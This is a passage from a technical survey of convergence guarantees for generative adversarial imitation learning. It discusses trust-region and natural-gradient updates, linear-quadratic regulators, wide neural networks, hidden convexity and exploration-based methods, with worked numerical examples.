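| Policy update | Policy updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | δ⁻² | δ⁻⁴ |
| Frank-Wolfe | δ⁻² | δ⁻⁴ |
| Trust region | δ⁻² | δ⁻³ |
| Trust region with entropy regulariser | δ⁻¹ | δ⁻² |
| Natural gradient | δ⁻² | δ⁻⁴ |

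All five results assume that F is strongly concave in the reward parameters, and each policy update comes after about log(1/δ) reward steps. The entropy regulariser speeds up the trust-region method but changes the objective. If the policy's score functions cannot represent the relative values of actions, natural gradient leaves an error that more iterations do not remove.

We still have to show that a small value of Φ implies a small difference in reward. Guan and colleagues bound this difference by δ plus the largest possible penalty. With μ = 0.3 and B = 1, that penalty is 0.15, as large as the whole mismatch in the lane example. For a linear reward, the formula for Φ gives a much tighter bound. If the policy class contains the expert and there is no entropy term, then Φ ≤ δ implies ‖m‖ ≤ √(2μδ) for small δ, which is 0.077 at δ = 0.01.

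Strong concavity is the most realistic of these assumptions, since a quadratic penalty ensures it when the reward is linear. Mixing is also easier to ensure here than in Chen and colleagues' theorem, because Guan and colleagues sample from an environment that restarts with probability 1 − γ at every step. The influence of the starting state therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ per step under every policy.

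Coverage is a far stricter requirement. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, C is 100,000, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 requires a slope of at most 10⁻⁷. If every episode starts in the same state, the smallest ζ(s) is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A simulator that can start episodes in any state solves this problem for a small finite task, but the humanoid's states are continuous, so their starting probabilities have no positive minimum.

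### Linear-quadratic control

Some control problems have no flat regions even with continuous states. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, studied GAIL for linear quadratic regulators. The state x and action u follow

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big),$$

and the policy is u = −Kx. The learner adjusts the matrix K to lower its cost, while the inner player adjusts the cost matrices Q and R to separate learner from expert.

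For example, let x be a single number that starts at 1 and changes by u at each step, with Q = R = 1. The total cost is

$$\frac{1+K^2}{K(2-K)},\qquad 0<K<2,$$

with a minimum of 1.62 at K = 0.62. At K = 0.1, the cost is 5.3 and the slope is −49. Outside the range from 0 to 2, the state does not settle and the cost is infinite. The slope grows as the policy approaches this boundary, whereas in the logistic example it vanished for the worst policies.

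In general, the cost satisfies the PŁ condition in K. The PŁ constant is positive only if the starting states vary in every direction, so this result also depends on coverage.

The algorithm takes a gradient step on K and then a projected gradient step on Q and R, both with exact gradients. Cai and colleagues prove that the gradient norm reaches ε within order ε⁻² iterations, using a potential function much like the one Chen and colleagues later used. Stationarity implies optimality here because the penalised problem has only one stationary pair, which is also its saddle point.

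The cost-parameter step must be short enough relative to the policy step to keep the system stable, and long enough for the potential to decrease. Both conditions can hold if the smallest allowed eigenvalues of Q and R are large enough.

The paper's abstract states a geometric rate, but the theorem proves this rate only after some iteration N and gives no bound on N. Near the saddle point, the cost is strongly convex in K, and the best achievable cost is strongly concave in the cost parameters. The geometric rate also requires the saddle point's cost parameters to lie strictly inside their allowed set.

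The limit may also differ slightly from the expert. Cai and colleagues show that a saddle point reproduces the expert when there is no penalty, but their convergence theorem requires a strongly convex penalty. If the saddle point's cost parameters lie in the interior of the allowed set, the mismatch between learner and expert equals the gradient of the penalty at those parameters. The mismatch is therefore zero only if they also minimise the penalty. GAIL with a linear reward and no entropy term avoids this problem because its penalty is lowest at θ = 0, which is also the best response when the features match.

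### Natural gradients

Natural policy gradient removes the flat region in the one-state task without changing the parameter. It divides the gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the parameter affects the action probabilities. For a logistic policy this is σ(1 − σ), exactly the factor that made the slope small. With an optimal reward and a step size of η, the update becomes

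$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\eta\,\big(\sigma(\omega)-0.9\big).$$

With η = 1, it gets from ω = −6 past 0 in eight steps, compared with about 470 for ordinary gradient descent.

When every state has its own softmax parameters, the natural gradient step multiplies each action probability by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and rescales. Consider the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Each step lowers this divergence by at least

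$$\eta\sum_s d_{\mathrm{expert}}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_{\mathrm{expert}}(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q(s,a),$$

minus an error of order η². The sum is 1 − γ times the expert's advantage over the learner under the current reward. Starting from a uniform policy over k actions, the divergence is at most log k, so over T steps the average advantage is at most of order

$$\frac{\log k}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta T}+\eta .$$

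With η = 1/√T, this falls like 1/√T.

This bound replaces the gradient inequality that failed in the classical proof. It applies only to comparisons with the expert, which are the only ones imitation needs. The usual argument for concave functions handles the reward updates. The algorithm outputs a policy that picks one of the policies from the run at random before each episode, so the bound on the average also holds for the output.

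The policy steps must be short. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) repeats a common claim that training reaches the expert's occupancy measure if the discriminator is optimal at every iteration. It describes the policy step as fully maximising the reward derived from the discriminator. In the one-state task, training with an optimal discriminator and full maximisation cycles. A learner that takes the first action half the time switches to always taking it. The new discriminator then gives the second action a higher reward, so the learner switches to that one, and it keeps alternating without ever settling at 90%.

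### Very wide networks

Zhang and colleagues extended the natural-gradient argument to the case where two-layer ReLU networks represent the policy, the reward and the action values. Each iteration takes one natural gradient step on the policy and one ascent step on the reward, both with step size 1/√T. After T iterations, the expected ℛ-distance to the expert is of order 1/√T, plus a bias from the reward penalty.

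The argument still works because a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. Training changes each weight so little that almost all units stay active for the same inputs as at the start. With m hidden units, the linearisation error of the policy at iteration k is of order k·m^(−1/4). Its average over T iterations is of order T·m^(−1/4), so keeping it below 1/√T requires m of order T⁶. If the constants are all 1, an error of 0.1 needs 100 iterations and a trillion hidden units, whereas Chen and colleagues' reward network has about 1,500 hidden units.

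Each policy update also requires training the action-value network for a number of steps at least proportional to m. The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities have a particular linear form.

Sampling errors make a coverage assumption necessary again. The proof uses the expert's visit frequencies but estimates action values from the learner's data, so it assumes a bound C_h on the mismatch between the expert's visit frequencies and the learner's. If the expert spends 10% of its time in a state where the learner spends 0.1%, C_h is at least 3. If the learner spends 0.001% there, C_h is at least 32, and reaching the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many samples. The bound has to hold at every iteration, including the early ones, when an untrained robot may fall over before it reaches most of the expert's states.

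Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a related result for inverse reinforcement learning in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*. They seek the reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's actions most likely. Their single-loop algorithm updates the action-value function and the reward once each per iteration, with different step sizes. If the networks are wide enough, it takes on the order of δ⁻⁸ steps to find a reward within δ of the global optimum. This rate does not transfer directly to GAIL, because it was derived for a two-level maximum-likelihood problem and not for GAIL's minimax problem.

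### Hidden convexity

Gradient domination also follows from hidden convexity. Write Φ(x) = H(c(x)), with H convex and c the change of variables. Moving a fraction t of the way from c(x) to the minimiser lowers Φ by at least t times the gap Φ(x) − min Φ. If the transformed set has diameter D and the inverse of c stretches distances by at most a factor K_c, then x itself moves at most tK_cD. The gradient therefore satisfies

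$$\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|\;\ge\;\frac{\Phi(x)-\min\Phi}{K_c\,D}.$$

For the logistic policy, c is σ, and its inverse becomes infinitely steep near 0 and 1, so no finite K_c exists. For policies given by action probabilities, c maps the policy to its occupancy measure. Recovering the policy from this measure requires a division that magnifies small differences in rarely visited states. The coverage constant measures how stable this division is.

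*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) applies this to two players acting in a shared environment. Each player's objective is convex or concave in its own occupancy measure but not in its policy. A small penalty on the maximising player's occupancy measure gives the inner problem a constrained version of the PŁ condition. Alternating policy gradients then need on the order of δ⁻⁶ iterations to find a pair of policies within δ of a Nash equilibrium, and a nested version needs on the order of δ⁻⁵·⁵. If the objective is strongly convex and strongly concave in the two occupancy measures, both methods need only on the order of log(1/δ) iterations.

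Kalogiannis and colleagues mention imitation learning only as an application that could benefit, but their general theorem for alternating updates also applies to GAIL. It requires the policy parameters to be the action probabilities and the reward to be linear with a quadratic penalty. With unbiased gradient samples and one step per player in each iteration, the method reaches a policy and reward where neither player has a first-order gain above ε. This takes on the order of κ²ε⁻² iterations with batches of order κ²ε⁻².

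At that pair, the learner could gain at most Cε, by gradient domination, and the reward player at most ε, by concavity. The duality gap is therefore at most (C + 1)ε, which makes it a sensible target again despite the nonconvexity. But with C = 100,000, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 requires ε to be about 10⁻⁷, and the number of samples is then of order 10²⁸, before counting κ.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis study games between neural networks whose objective is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. Each player satisfies the PŁ condition with a constant proportional to σ_min², where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of its outputs with respect to its weights. In the one-state task, the Jacobian is the sigmoid's derivative, σ(1 − σ), so σ_min² is about 0.000006 at ω = −6. The guarantee no longer holds if training drives σ_min to zero,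 which is called rank collapse.

Their proof rules this out by showing that the weights never leave a ball around their random starting values, inside which σ_min stays large. Alternating updates then converge geometrically with high probability. The proof requires a width of order n³/d for n training points with d inputs each. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, this is about 100 million hidden units, ignoring constants. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also note that keeping the weights in the ball requires starting mildly close to equilibrium, so the result is less informative about training from a poor start. The training data are also fixed, whereas in GAIL every policy update changes how often the agent visits each state.

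### Exploration instead of coverage

An algorithm can also explore unfamiliar states instead of depending on its policy to visit them already. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm does this with a bonus for unfamiliar actions. It works from a single fixed starting state, where Guan and colleagues' constant would be infinite.

The bound contains the generalised eluder dimension instead of a coverage constant. This dimension measures how much two value functions that nearly agree on all past data can still differ at the next state and action, summed over the run. For a finite table, it is roughly the number of state-action pairs times a logarithm of the number of episodes. The theorem is useful for larger problems only if this dimension stays small for the chosen function class.

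Earlier methods with exploration and general function classes needed on the order of δ⁻² expert trajectories and δ⁻² episodes. Zhou and colleagues need only on the order of δ⁻¹ of each, even for experts with stochastic policies. The two results are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues bound a regularised duality gap, while the earlier work bounds the ordinary difference in reward.

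*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also combines imitation with exploration bonuses. It analyses a version that uses optimistic natural policy gradient, which is easier to study than PPO. The practical version runs GAIL with PPO and rewards the agent for spreading its visits across states.
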